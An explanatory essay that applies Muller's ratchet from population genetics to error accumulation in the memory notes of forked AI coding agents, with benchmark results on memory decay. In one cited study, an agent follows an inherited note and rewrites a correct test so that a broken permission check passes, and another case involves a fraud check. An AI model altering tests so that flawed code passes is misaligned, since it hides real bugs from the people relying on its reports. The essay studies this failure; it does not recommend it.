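# Error accumulation and Muller's ratchet in forked agent memory

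## Forked agents, inherited memory and the question of accumulating error

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and using each result to choose the next action. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. The notes are ordinary text, so whoever runs the agent can copy them and start a second agent from the copy. The second agent then begins with everything the first had written down, including its mistakes.

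A similar problem occurs in organisms that reproduce asexually. Each organism passes its whole genome to its offspring, including any harmful mutations, and in small populations these mutations can accumulate until the population dies out. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after a device that turns only one way. Whether a line of copied agents must accumulate bad notes as irreversibly is an open question, and the answer depends on how the agents' memory works.

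### Memory kept as text

Training sets a language model's numerical weights, and in an agent of this kind they stay fixed afterwards. The model works from the text in its context window, the text it can read at once, and a new session starts with none of the previous session's work in that window. To carry anything over, the agent has to write it to a file and read the file again next time. This saved text is its memory store, and each entry, whether a rule, a summary or a reminder, is a note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent retrieves stored text for a task, acts on it, and adds the outcome to the store. Because the weights are fixed, anything the agent learns while working has to come from the stored experience and how it uses it.

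Notes in the store are trimmed and rewritten as new ones are added. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps an index file of its own notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it into every conversation, whichever limit comes first. According to Anthropic, anything past the limit is left out the next time the file loads. When the file nears the limit, the program prompts the model to keep one line per entry, move detail into separate files, and merge or drop stale entries. Consolidation means rewriting earlier notes and raw records (the unedited logs of what an agent did and observed) into something shorter and more general. A note that has been in the store for months may therefore have been paraphrased more than once.

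*The Memory Trap*, a 2026 study of how agents overgeneralise from ordinary interactions, gives an example of an inherited note causing an error. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had repaired ten stale tests, automatic checks that still expected the program's old behaviour. The code was read-only, so changing the tests was the right repair. The agent left later sessions a note to fix the test rather than the code. In a later task, the test was right but the code had a broken permission check. The agent with the note spotted the bug but still rewrote the test to allow a user with an unknown role to delete things. Without the note, the agent kept the failing test and reported the bug.

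Notes by another model, Claude Sonnet 5, caused the same failure on a fraud check that flagged a transaction only when every warning signal fired. All six notes led the agent to rewrite the correct test, while without memory the agent kept the expected values in all 12 sessions. These cases illustrate the failure but don't establish how often it happens in real projects. A successor might have trouble catching the bad note because it is short and looks sensible, and in a real project it would sit among correct notes, such as the build command or the location of the server code.

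### What a fork copies

A fork is a new agent started from a copy of an existing agent's memory store. A lineage is a chain of agents, each forked from the one before, and a generation is the span from one fork to the next. In a serial lineage, every agent leaves one successor and retires. In a branching lineage, an agent leaves several, and someone can compare the siblings and choose which to continue.

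Forking copies the parent's memory store exactly, so it adds no new errors. Errors arise while an agent is working, before or after a fork, when the model misreads a result, overgeneralizes or shortens a note badly. In living cells, by contrast, copying DNA itself introduces mutations.

Language models can make copying errors when they have to write out their own offspring. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) followed one lineage of models that generate the code from which their successors develop. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest contained sampling errors, all of them lethal, because the text was almost all code and nearly any change to it would break the program. The researchers then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program copies but never runs. In one offspring, "ever" had become "evs." in a comment, and the error passed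 to all 20 of its children and to all 20 offspring of one of those children. An agent that inherits its notes as a copied file avoids this source of error. Some handovers do include a new summary written for the successor, but any errors there come from writing the summary, and an agent that summarised its notes for its own later use would run the same risk.

Suppose someone copies an agent's memory store, starts a successor from the copy and switches the original off. The successor reads exactly the text that the original would have read. If it also runs the same model and has the same files and conversation available, it is in the same position as an agent that kept running. Studies of single long-running agents are therefore relevant to serial lineages too, even if the studies involved no forking.

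It also means that rewrites matter more than forks. If, for illustration, each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving a given note intact, the note has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 rewrites. That chance is the same whether one agent does all 100 rewrites or each of 100 successive forks does one, but a lineage that forks 100 times without rewriting the store loses nothing.

The best evidence on this point comes from Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and compared two arrangements. In one, a single agent played a world eight times (eight "lives") and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had learned about as much as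 the single agent had after four.

Two further chains separate the possible causes. When every new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. In the other chain, players still received only a 300-character note, but the writer of each note could consult the record of every earlier life. That recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where the loss was largest, which indicates that most of the loss came from summarising summaries.

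Repeated rewriting can do harm even without a handover. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory and had it update a memory store after each one. Within ten rounds, its accuracy on those same puzzles had fallen to about 53%.

The equivalence between forking and carrying on has limits. A successor that gets the notes but not the conversation loses whatever the notes left out, and a successor running a different model may read the same note differently. In a branching lineage, the equivalence also fails because siblings can be better or worse than one another.

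### Three conditions for a ratchet

In 1964, the American geneticist Hermann Joseph Muller compared the buildup of harmful mutations in asexual populations to a ratchet. Without sex, offspring inherit the genome as one block, so they carry at least as many harmful mutations as their parent unless a rare new mutation reverses an earlier one. Once the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations have died out or acquired another, the population ordinarily cannot return to the lower number.

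Muller's ratchet can operate in agents' memory stores only if three conditions hold together. First, new errors must keep appearing in each generation, not only while the agent is new to its work. Second, the errors must persist, with no one correcting or deleting the notes or restoring an older copy. Third, selection must fail to remove them, because whoever chooses which forks to continue overlooks the errors or accidentally loses the cleanest store. If new errors stop appearing, the total levels off. Errors also need not build up if someone reliably undoes them or reliably keeps the cleaner fork.

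Agents differ most from animals on the second condition, irreversibility. An animal cannot inspect its genome and repair a faulty gene, but an agent can check a note against the actual code and delete it if it is wrong. Forking also leaves the old store intact, if somebody keeps it. Muller could therefore take irreversibility more or less for granted, but for agents it has to be demonstrated. It is still possible, though. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a faulty rule does not revise the logs of work an agent did while following it, and a later consolidation may infer the same rule again from those logs. They call this error reproduction, and they found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it.

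A serial lineage has no siblings to select among, so only correction can help. With several forks, selection is possible but may favor the wrong one. For example, if an operator keeps whichever fork passes the most tests, the fork with the bad note about fixing the test looks better than a sibling that leaves a correct test failing and reports the bug.

### Three kinds of bad note

A memory error is a note that is false, or that has lost a detail or condition it needs to be true. Such an error can arise in three ways, any of which could have produced the note about tests.

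In the actual case, the note was false when written, because ten stale tests do not justify a rule about every failing test. But the agent could have first written an accurate note, saying that the tests in one folder were stale and that repairs there should change the test. If a later rewrite dropped the folder to save space, the true note would become false. Zhang and colleagues list this loss of a lesson's conditions among the mechanisms behind faulty memory. The note could also have been right while the team was replacing an old test suite, then become outdated because nobody updated the store when the team finished.

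False and degraded notes resemble mutations because the agent's own writing introduces a new defect into the text its successors inherit. An outdated note is more like an animal adapted to a climate that no longer exists, because its text stayed the same while the project changed. Even an agent that never rewrote its notes would accumulate outdated ones. Counting these together with false and degraded notes will therefore produce what looks like a ratchet but may only reflect changes in the project over time.

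The distinction also matters for repair. Claude Code records when the model last wrote a memory file, which Anthropic presents as a sign of how current the fact is. The date gives a reader reason to doubt an old note, but it doesn't help identify a note that was wrong from the start. Rewriting a note also renews its date, so an old claim can look recent.

### What current products offer

Forking is already a standard command, though it copies mostly the conversation. In Claude Code, `/branch` copies the conversation so far and moves the user into the copy, and Anthropic states that the original stays intact. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, the equivalent command in its coding agent Codex, `/fork`, clones the conversation into a new thread and leaves the old transcript untouched.

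In its guide for developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic warns that a fork branches the conversation history but not the file system, where the notes are stored. On each machine, Claude Code keeps one memory directory per code repository, and all working copies of the repository share it. Two forks working on the same project will therefore read and write the same notes by default. They are not separate lineages in the biological sense, because an error written by one is immediately available to the other. To get separate lineages, a user has to give each fork its own copy of the memory directory.

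The contents of a copied conversation also vary. Long sessions are compacted, meaning a summary replaces the earlier messages. According to Anthropic, when someone resumes a compacted session, Claude continues from the last summary and any messages it did not cover, including later ones, without reloading the summarised messages. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts after a retention period but keeps memory files until the user or the model edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the evidence that would correct it is gone.

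Codex, by contrast, generates memory files in the background from earlier threads, though this feature was off by default as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Memories* lists separate settings for the model that extracts notes from a thread and the model that consolidates all the notes. The files hold summaries along with supporting evidence from past threads. OpenAI advises teams to put rules that must always apply into checked-in documents and to treat the memories only as an aid to recall.

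Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for developers, comes closest to treating a memory store as something that can be passed on. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of up to 10,000 notes, which a developer can attach to successive or parallel sessions with read-write or read-only access. Each change saves a version that is kept for at least 30 days. There is no restore button, so a developer undoes a bad edit by fetching the old version and writing it back.

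The same service has a feature in research preview that clones a store and rewrites the copy. Anthropic's *Dreams* says the feature exists because a store accumulates "duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries" over many sessions. A dream reads the store and up to 100 past transcripts, then produces a new, reorganised store and leaves the old one unchanged. In effect, this is a fork followed by consolidation. The transcripts at least give the rewriting model some raw records to work from, which helped in Liu's experiment, and a developer who dislikes the new store can discard it.

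### The missing experiment

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have forked agents with memory over many generations, counted the errors in their stores and tested for a ratchet. Liu's chain is the closest, but it is a serial lineage of eight agents with no siblings or selection. *Hyperagents* (2026) covers far more generations. Its self-modifying agents built their own time-stamped memory without being told to, and used their notes on a success in generation 55 and a failure in generation 66 to make the improvements in generation 67. The paper presents this as accumulating knowledge, which it may well be, but the same memory can also accumulate errors.

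Work that borrows directly from population genetics has so far studied model weights. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a six-generation experiment in which three lineages of models each learned a new skill every generation and could merge with one another. The skills were stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, so the results apply to written notes only by analogy.

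A direct test looks feasible. It would need several lineages running in parallel, a rule for choosing which forks continue, and a way to tell true notes from false ones. Liu's worlds already meet the last requirement, because their rules come as a list of 323 facts that anyone can check a note against.

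## How Muller's ratchet works in asexual populations

Muller described the idea in words in 1964, in the introductory paper for a new journal. According to *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, Joe Felsenstein, another American geneticist, named it "Muller's ratchet" ten years later.

Muller's argument explains why the load, the number of harmful mutations in a genome, doesn't fall, but not how quickly it rises. The speed matters because a ratchet that turned once in ten million years would threaten very few species. The mathematician John Haigh published the first quantitative model in 1978, and most later work builds on it.

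### Haigh's model

The model has three parameters. N is the number of individuals, which stays constant. U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring, and s is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. In *How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007), each of the N individuals in a new generation has one parent drawn at random from the previous generation, with fitter individuals more likely to be drawn. A parent with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)^k. If s is 0.02, one mutation lowers fitness by 2% and five lower it by nearly 10%.

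The offspring inherits all k of its parent's mutations and gains a random number of new ones. That number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events. With U = 0.1, about 90% of offspring gain no new mutations, 9% gain one, and the rest gain more. In this model, every mutation is equally harmful and none is ever reversed.

In a population so large that chance hardly matters, mutation adds to the load while selection reduces it, because heavily loaded parents leave fewer offspring. If the loads follow a Poisson distribution with mean m, selection lowers the mean to m(1 − s), and mutation then raises it by U. The mean stays constant when m(1 − s) + U = m, which gives m = U/s. With this mean, a share e^(−U/s) of individuals have no mutations, so the least-loaded class has about N × e^(−U/s) members.

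With N = 1,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average individual carries five mutations and only about 7 carry none. Halving U to 0.05 halves the average number of mutations but raises the mutation-free class from 7 to about 82, because the size of that class depends exponentially on U/s. Doubling s to 0.04 instead would enlarge the class by the same amount.

Average fitness at this balance is e^(−U), or about 90.5% of a mutation-free individual's fitness when U is 0.1. It doesn't depend on s, because milder mutations each do less harm but selection removes them more slowly, so more of them build up and the total loss of fitness is the same.

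### A click, step by step

At mutation-selection balance, a population of 1,000 has seven mutation-free individuals. Because the average fitness is 0.905, each of them leaves about 1/0.905, or 1.105, offspring on average, and 90.5% of those offspring escape a new mutation. Each mutation-free parent therefore leaves an average of one mutation-free offspring. The class only just replaces itself, so by chance it could have five members or nine in the next generation.

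Selection pulls the mutation-free class back towards its usual size. If the class shrinks and stays small, the population's average fitness falls, the remaining mutation-free individuals gain a larger advantage over the rest, and their numbers tend to recover. But with s at 0.02, this pull is weak compared with random fluctuations in such a small group.

The chance that all seven fail to leave a mutation-free offspring in the same generation is only about 1 in 1,100. But after a run of bad luck there might be only two left, and the chance is then about 1 in 7. In small classes, most losses come at the end of a slow decline. Baake and Gabriel, in *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, give the chance of losing a full-sized class in one generation as a rough estimate of how often the ratchet turns, but warn that it is accurate only when turns are very rare.

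The ratchet clicks when the last mutation-free individual dies without leaving mutation-free offspring. The fittest remaining individuals then carry one mutation, and in the model they cannot produce offspring with none.

By Haigh's method, about 34 of the 1,000 individuals carry a single mutation just after the click. Until then, mutated offspring of the mutation-free class had replenished this group. Without that supply, the single-mutation class shrinks to about 11 members over the next 80 generations. It then drifts around seven, as the mutation-free class did, until it disappears too. Once the population has settled, the distribution of loads is the same as before the click, except that everyone has one more mutation and is 2% less fit.

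After the first click, every individual has at least one damaged gene, but not necessarily the same one. One may have a damaged gene A and another a damaged gene B. The population still has intact copies of both genes, but they are in different individuals, and asexual reproduction cannot combine them.

### How often the ratchet clicks

Haigh's model is simple, but nobody has found an exact formula for the ratchet's speed. In *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations*, Metzger and Eule (2018) explain that this is because the fate of the least-loaded class depends on the average fitness of the rest of the population, which itself fluctuates, partly in response to the least-loaded class. Mathematicians were still publishing approximations in 2026, including *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*.

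*Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that the ratchet is certain to click eventually in a population of any size, as long as the mutation rate and the fitness lost per mutation are above zero. In Haigh's version, every generation has some chance that all N offspring acquire a mutation at once, and because that chance never goes away, it will eventually happen. With 1,000 individuals and U = 0.1, however, the chance is about 1 in 10^1021 per generation, so this certainty has little practical meaning, and what matters is whether the clicks come soon enough to do damage.

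Haigh noticed that the time between clicks grows in proportion to the size of the least-loaded class, at least when that class has between 1 and 25 members. Etheridge and colleagues extended this with an index, γ = U / (s × ln(NU)). As a rule of thumb, clicks become exponentially rare when γ is below 0.5, occur at a moderate rate when it is between 0.5 and 1, and are frequent when it is above 1. In the middle range, the waiting time is still roughly proportional to the size of the least-loaded class.

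| N | U | s | Average load | Least-loaded class | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 7 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 82 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 82 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 67 | 0.72 |
| 250,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 1,700 | 0.49 |

By this rule, halving the mutation rate in a population of 1,000 slows the ratchet considerably but does not stop it. At s = 0.02, a population needs about 3,000 individuals to bring γ down to 0.5 if U is 0.05, and about 220,000 if U is 0.1. A larger population can therefore offset a higher mutation rate, but the size required rises steeply.

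When clicks are rare, they also come without warning. Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger (2025), in *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model*, studied a variant of the ratchet in which competition between two individuals depends only on which has fewer mutations, not on how many fewer. They proved that in large populations with slow clicking, clicks occur at random, as in radioactive decay. Once a population has settled down after a click, the chance that it will soon click again does not depend on how much time has passed.

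### What slows or stops the ratchet

The proof that the ratchet must click depends on Haigh's assumptions, and real organisms violate several of them. One is that the genome has unlimited sites for damage. In *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet*, Schoenmeyr and Wilke simulated genomes with a fixed number of genes, each of which can break only once. In one run without repair, the population lost 70% of its genes in the first 1,000 generations but only another 10% in the following 100,000. As genes break, fewer are left to break, so harmful mutations become rarer and the least-loaded class grows. When this happens depends on how the mutation rate per gene compares with s. If the rate is far below s, the ratchet stops after a few clicks. At intermediate rates, the population may lose a large part of its genome before the ratchet stops, and if the rate is too high, it loses every gene.

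Back mutations, which reverse earlier mutations, are rare in nature because a gene can break in many ways but only one specific change restores it. Schoenmeyr and Wilke found that they made little difference to the ratchet's speed unless they were about as common as harmful mutations. However, Baake and Gabriel explain that any rate of back mutation eventually matters. A heavily damaged genome has many broken sites to repair and few intact ones to break, so at some mutation load, back mutations balance new harmful ones.

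Compensating mutations, which offset the harm through changes elsewhere in the genome without undoing the original damage, work in a similar way. In models where fitness depends on distance from an optimum, the share of new mutations that are compensating grows as fitness falls, and eventually the decline stops. The genes keep changing, but average fitness holds steady, though it may be well below where it started. Baake and Gabriel leave open how common compensating mutations are in real organisms.

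The ratchet also depends on how harmful the mutations are. If some do more harm than others, populations last much longer, although the ratchet still turns. If each additional mutation does more harm than the one before, the ratchet can stop, because selection grows stronger as mutations accumulate. But that result assumed that all mutations were alike, and the ratchet started again when modellers let their effects vary.

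Muller's remedy was recombination. If one parent has a damaged gene A and the other a damaged gene B, a child can inherit A from the second and B from the first and carry neither defect. Sex can thus rebuild a least-loaded class that the population has lost. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* points out that in microbes that take up DNA from their surroundings, recombination can reverse the ratchet only until a mutation has spread to the whole population, because after that no partner has an intact copy. The paper allows one exception, for DNA from dead cells that decays very slowly, because it may still contain the old version.

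### Mutational meltdown

In Haigh's model the population can never die out, because its size is fixed and only relative fitness matters. A thousand badly damaged individuals produce the next thousand as reliably as a thousand healthy ones. In 1990 Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel introduced a model that allows extinction. Each individual produces a fixed number of offspring, which survive with a probability equal to their fitness, and the habitat has room for a limited number of adults.

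The ratchet then does no visible harm for a long time. If each female has 500 young and most would die for lack of space anyway, the population can lose many of them to mutations without shrinking. With s = 0.02, an individual needs 308 mutations before its expected number of surviving young drops below one. Once the average individual reaches that point, the population begins to shrink. A smaller population has a smaller least-loaded class, so the ratchet turns faster, fitness falls further and the population shrinks again. Lynch and Gabriel call this feedback mutational meltdown, and it quickly ends in extinction. The ratchet itself doesn't require the population size to change, and it may run for thousands of generations before a meltdown starts.

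Mutations of intermediate harm are the most dangerous. Very mild ones accumulate quickly but do little harm, and selection removes severe ones before they can spread. According to Baake and Gabriel, extinction comes several orders of magnitude sooner at an intermediate value of s. Recombination slows the accumulation of mutations in small populations, but they add that meltdown still threatens sexual populations of up to about 1,000 individuals.

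### One offspring per generation

When N is 1, the parent is still chosen in proportion to fitness, but there is only one candidate, so selection has no effect however many mutations it carries. The offspring inherits its parent's k mutations and gains U more on average, so the expected load rises by U every generation.

The fitness loss per mutation, s, no longer affects how fast mutations accumulate, only how much damage they do. With U = 0.1, a line has about 10 mutations after 100 generations, and at s = 0.02 these lower its fitness by about 18%. In a very large population with the same U and s, the average number of mutations per individual would have levelled off at five.

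Biologists call this a mutation-accumulation line. They breed each generation from one randomly chosen offspring to remove most selection, so they can see how often mutations arise and what effects they have. Some selection remains, because a mutation that kills its carrier or makes it sterile ends the line.

In one type of experiment, researchers transfer viruses from culture to culture and let a single virus found each new culture. The viruses lose fitness, but this is not strictly Muller's ratchet. Baake and Gabriel pass on a caution from the geneticist Brian Charlesworth that the result simply demonstrates that harmful mutations occur. In the ratchet, selection works against these mutations but fails because the class with the fewest harmful mutations dies out by chance, whereas a single line has no competition. A serial lineage of agents is also a single line, and a later section applies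 the model to it.

Keeping even a few individuals, rather than one, can greatly reduce the loss of fitness. Schoenmeyr and Wilke discuss an experiment in which lines of the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* were reduced to a single cell 60 times. Five of the lines lost fitness. Two took twice as long to reproduce as before, and the other three took 10% to 15% longer. In simulations with roughly comparable settings, populations reduced to one individual deteriorated, while those that kept more than 10 to 50 did not go on losing genes. This threshold holds for bacteria because their mutation rate is low, at an estimated 0.0014 to 0.0072 harmful mutations per genome per generation, far below the 0.1 in the worked example.

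### Mice cloned from clones

Mammals do not normally reproduce asexually, but researchers can propagate them asexually by cloning. In March 2026, Wakayama and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that they had re-cloned mice for 58 generations before the line failed, making each generation from cells of the previous one. When cloned females mated with males, their descendants recovered.

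To clone a mouse, researchers move the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose nucleus has been removed. Every cell of the clone therefore inherits the mutations that the body cell had accumulated, and so does the next clone made from it. Serial cloning is closer to a mutation-accumulation line than to Haigh's population, because the only selection is the loss of clones that fail to develop or die before they can supply cells.

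The theory of recombination predicts this recovery. A male contributes a second set of genes with no history of serial cloning, so his intact copies can compensate for damaged ones in the offspring. In later generations, recombination can separate the damaged genes from the good ones. The line's decline was irreversible only while it had no other source of genes. Mating does not fully isolate the effect of these new genes, because cloning can also disturb the chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and sexual reproduction resets many of those marks.

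### A clonal fish that should have died out

The Amazon molly, a fish from Texas and Mexico, has reproduced clonally for about 100,000 years. All Amazon mollies are female, and they descend from a cross between two sexual species, *Poecilia latipinna* and *Poecilia mexicana*. Their eggs need sperm from a related species to start developing, but normally discard the father's genes, so the daughters are copies of their mothers.

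*Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet in the diploid Amazon molly* (Loewe and Lamatsch, 2008) used formulas and 24,251 simulations to estimate how quickly the ratchet would drive the fish extinct. At the paper's best estimate of U, 0.4, the fish should have died out within a few thousand years. The paper calls the conflict between this prediction and the fish's survival a "genomic decay paradox". The mollies did not seem to be in decline either, since pregnant females carried about as many embryos as *P. mexicana* females.

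Much depends on U, however. These are the shortest extinction times that Loewe and Lamatsch found at each rate, for mutations of the most dangerous size:

| U | Predicted time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | 50,000 years |
| 0.05 | 200,000 years |
| 0.01 | 3 million years |

Later accounts usually give the prediction as less than 10,000 years, but that holds only for the higher mutation rates. At a rate of 0.05, near the bottom of the range that Loewe and Lamatsch thought credible, there may be no paradox. At high rates, a larger population would not resolve the paradox, because even ten million breeding females would not have saved the species.

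Ricemeyer and colleagues looked for the damage directly in a genome study published in *Nature* in March 2026. Like most animals, the molly has two copies of each chromosome. One copy descends from *P. latipinna* and the other from *P. mexicana*, and the two have been inherited together since the original cross. The researchers assembled each copy separately, along with the genomes of the two sexual species, and reconstructed the ancestral genomes. They could then compare how the same genome had changed with and without sex.

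If the ratchet had been running, the clonal copies should have had an excess of mutations that alter proteins, relative to mutations that leave proteins unchanged, but the difference was negligible. Selection also seemed to be working, since the mollies' excess of mismatches between their two chromosome copies was 47% smaller for mutations likely to be seriously harmful than for neutral ones. Yet the clonal genomes had changed faster overall than those of their sexual relatives, so mutations were evidently arriving and something had to be removing the harmful ones.

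### Gene conversion

The researchers' explanation is gene conversion. When a chromosome breaks, the cell can repair it by copying the matching stretch from the other chromosome of the pair, which makes the two copies identical along that stretch. If only one of them carried a mutation, the repair may replace the mutation with the intact version, removing it from that fish and her descendants, or it may copy the mutation over the intact version, leaving both copies damaged.

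In the 19 mollies the team examined, converted stretches made up 6.3% of the genome on average. The team found 195,406 conversions at sites where a new mutation had arisen since the fishes' last common ancestor. The old version had replaced the mutation in 178,605 of these, and the mutation had replaced the old version in 16,801, a ratio of 10.6 to 1.

If repair favoured neither copy and selection played no part, the two results should be about equally common. The team attributes the imbalance to selection. A harmful mutation often does little damage while the other chromosome carries an intact copy. Once gene conversion has put the mutation on both chromosomes, it does its full harm, and the fish that carry it leave fewer young than those that have lost it. Gene conversion thus produces individuals with fewer mutations than their mothers, which cannot happen in Haigh's model, and selection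 can then favour them.

The uneven ratio is hard to explain without selection, because it varies with how harmful the mutations are. Gene conversion was most likely to have eliminated mutations that cut a protein short or scramble it, and the effect was weaker for those that change it slightly. A bias in the repair machinery could also produce an uneven ratio, but that bias should be the same however harmful a mutation is.

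### Whether gene conversion is frequent enough

Genomic evidence shows that gene conversion removes harmful mutations in the molly, but it doesn't show whether this happens fast enough to hold back the ratchet. In 2008, Loewe and Lamatsch considered this kind of exchange between a fish's own chromosomes and doubted that it could stop the ratchet alone. Even when they assumed far more of it than is realistic, the predicted extinction came too early.

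A modelling study from September 2026 gives another reason for doubt. Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed to Effectively Purge Deleterious Mutations*, began with a single gene. At equilibrium, the frequency of a harmful mutation in their model is

μ / [s(F + h − Fh)]

Here μ is the chance that the gene mutates, and h is the share of the fitness loss s that occurs when only one of the two copies is damaged. F measures how far gene conversion has made the two copies alike. In a fully asexual species, F equals c / [c + (1 − c)s], where c is the rate of gene conversion per generation.

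For a mutation with s = 0.02 that is almost harmless in a single copy (h = 0.01), gene conversion at a rate c of 4 in 10,000 cuts the mutation's frequency to about a third of what it would otherwise be. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, gene conversion cuts the frequency by only 5%. If the mutation does half its harm in a single copy (h = 0.5), even the higher rate lowers its frequency by just 2%, because selection can already act on the mutation without gene conversion.

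This formula leaves out chance, and therefore the ratchet, so Kopčak and Hartfield also simulated whole genomes in populations of 5,000. Strong purging needed a gene conversion rate of about 4 in 10,000 per site per generation, but a tenth of that rate could keep mutations from accumulating. Most measured rates lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The rate in rice may be far above that range, but that figure also includes larger exchanges between chromosomes.

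The molly's own genome gives a crude estimate of the conversion rate. If 6.3% of it has undergone conversion over some 100,000 generations, at about one generation a year, the rate is roughly 6 in 10 million per site per generation. This is probably too low, because it misses conversions that selection has since removed. But the true rate would have to be more than 60 times higher than this estimate to reach the level at which Kopčak and Hartfield's populations stopped accumulating mutations.

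A larger population may close part of the gap. When Kopčak and Hartfield doubled the population to 10,000, gene conversion appeared to start working at lower rates, which suggests that its effect depends on the rate multiplied by the number of individuals. Loewe and Lamatsch assumed an effective population of 316,000 mollies for their main predictions. If only this product mattered, a population of that size would need about 6 conversions per million sites per generation for strong purging, ten times the crude estimate. This is a large extrapolation from two population sizes, especially as the simulations changed the mutation rate and how harmful the mutations were along with the population size.

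The simulations also assumed that repair favours neither copy, and nobody knows whether that is true of the molly. A mutation rate lower than Loewe and Lamatsch's best estimate would also help, because gene conversion would have fewer mutations to remove. The father's genes occasionally enter the egg in this species, which would help too by bringing in DNA from a sexual population.

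## How errors enter an agent's memory

Forking copies a memory store exactly, so errors must enter when the model writes to the store. Consolidation is the riskiest kind of writing because the new text replaces existing notes.

### One consolidation step

Zhang and colleagues describe the memory update as a loop. The model reads the current notes with a new raw record and writes replacement notes. The program stores them, and at the next update the model reads them as established fact.

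Errors enter while the model is generating text, because nothing forces its fluent, plausible output to match the record. Zhang and colleagues argue that specific facts are the most likely to drop out, because the words that state them are the hardest to predict from the rest of the summary. Over many rewrites, the notes drift towards the model's generic version of a good lesson. This is their interpretation of the results, and they did not measure it directly.

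The instructions for updating memory can add to the drift. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the program sends the model a numbered list of existing notes with instructions to return a complete replacement list. The model can keep a note by giving its number, merge it with others or write a new one. The program deletes every note whose number the model leaves out. The prompt also includes an instruction to replace particular colours with general roles, such as "marker color".

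In one step that the paper prints in full, the store held a single note, about joining two grids side by side. The model read two solved puzzles about objects inside a frame and wrote two notes about frames. It did not list the old note's number, so that note was deleted, although side-by-side puzzles were one of the six kinds of puzzle in the experiment.

### One note after 50 rewrites

In another test, GPT-5-mini received the same training puzzle 50 times in a row and rewrote its memory each time. The puzzle's rule was to recolour the largest object. After the first rewrite, the memory's advice was to "compute a global metric (e.g., max size)" and make targeted edits to selected elements. After the 50th, the advice was to find "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute" and transform every object that has it.

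The last version no longer includes the word "size", so a reader knows to look for a maximum but not whether it is a maximum of size, height or something else. The note isn't false, and it is now clearer about which objects to change once the attribute is known. But much of the detail was already missing after the first rewrite, which replaced "recolour" with "targeted edits" and kept size only as an example in brackets.

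A longer note by GPT-5.4 changed in a different way. It covered puzzles in which only the objects inside a frame survive. The first version included instructions for mirroring those objects. A later version replaced these with a step for recolouring the objects, and the last version replaced that with a step for moving them. The procedure for finding the frame stayed almost word for word the same. The model kept what the puzzles had in common but replaced the details of one puzzle with those of another.

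### How performance rises and falls

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such losses matter, using five published benchmarks and one of their own. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text world, ScienceWorld has school-science tasks such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant, and WebShop has online shopping. AppWorld and Mind2Web test work in apps and on websites. The researchers' own benchmark, ARC-AGI Stream, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each combines one of six rules for choosing objects with one of seven ways to change them, so the researchers can tell which kind of puzzle a note came from.

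The model received the same raw records on three schedules: all at once, one kind of task at a time, or in a stream of small batches with an update after each. Only the stream resembles the situation of a working agent, which cannot wait to see every record before updating.

On ScienceWorld, with four records per update, the score rose until about the 20th update and then declined through the 100th. This happened at every store size, and in some cases the score fell below that of an agent without memory. On WebShop, the success rate was 0.64 with notes distilled from 8 examples but 0.20 with notes from 128, the same as with no notes. The WebShop figures come from a single memory method and 50 test sessions. But when the researchers tried seven published memory systems, each declined from its peak in at least one setting.

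The decline occurred even when the initial notes were good. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 distilled 768 successful records into ten notes, and a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote the notes 200 times. The largest of three test models completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes. With the rewritten notes, it completed 22, only three more than with no notes. A stronger model might have done less damage when rewriting the notes.

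In those experiments, the researchers decided when the model had to update its notes. They also ran four models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let each one inspect, revise and delete its notes as it chose:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 64 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 64 |
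| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 128 |

All four models improved and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory. The test had only 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's 12-point fall amounts to six puzzles. Measuring the fall from the best score also exaggerates it, because the best score is partly luck. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles, which is harder to explain by luck.

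### The 19 puzzles, repeated

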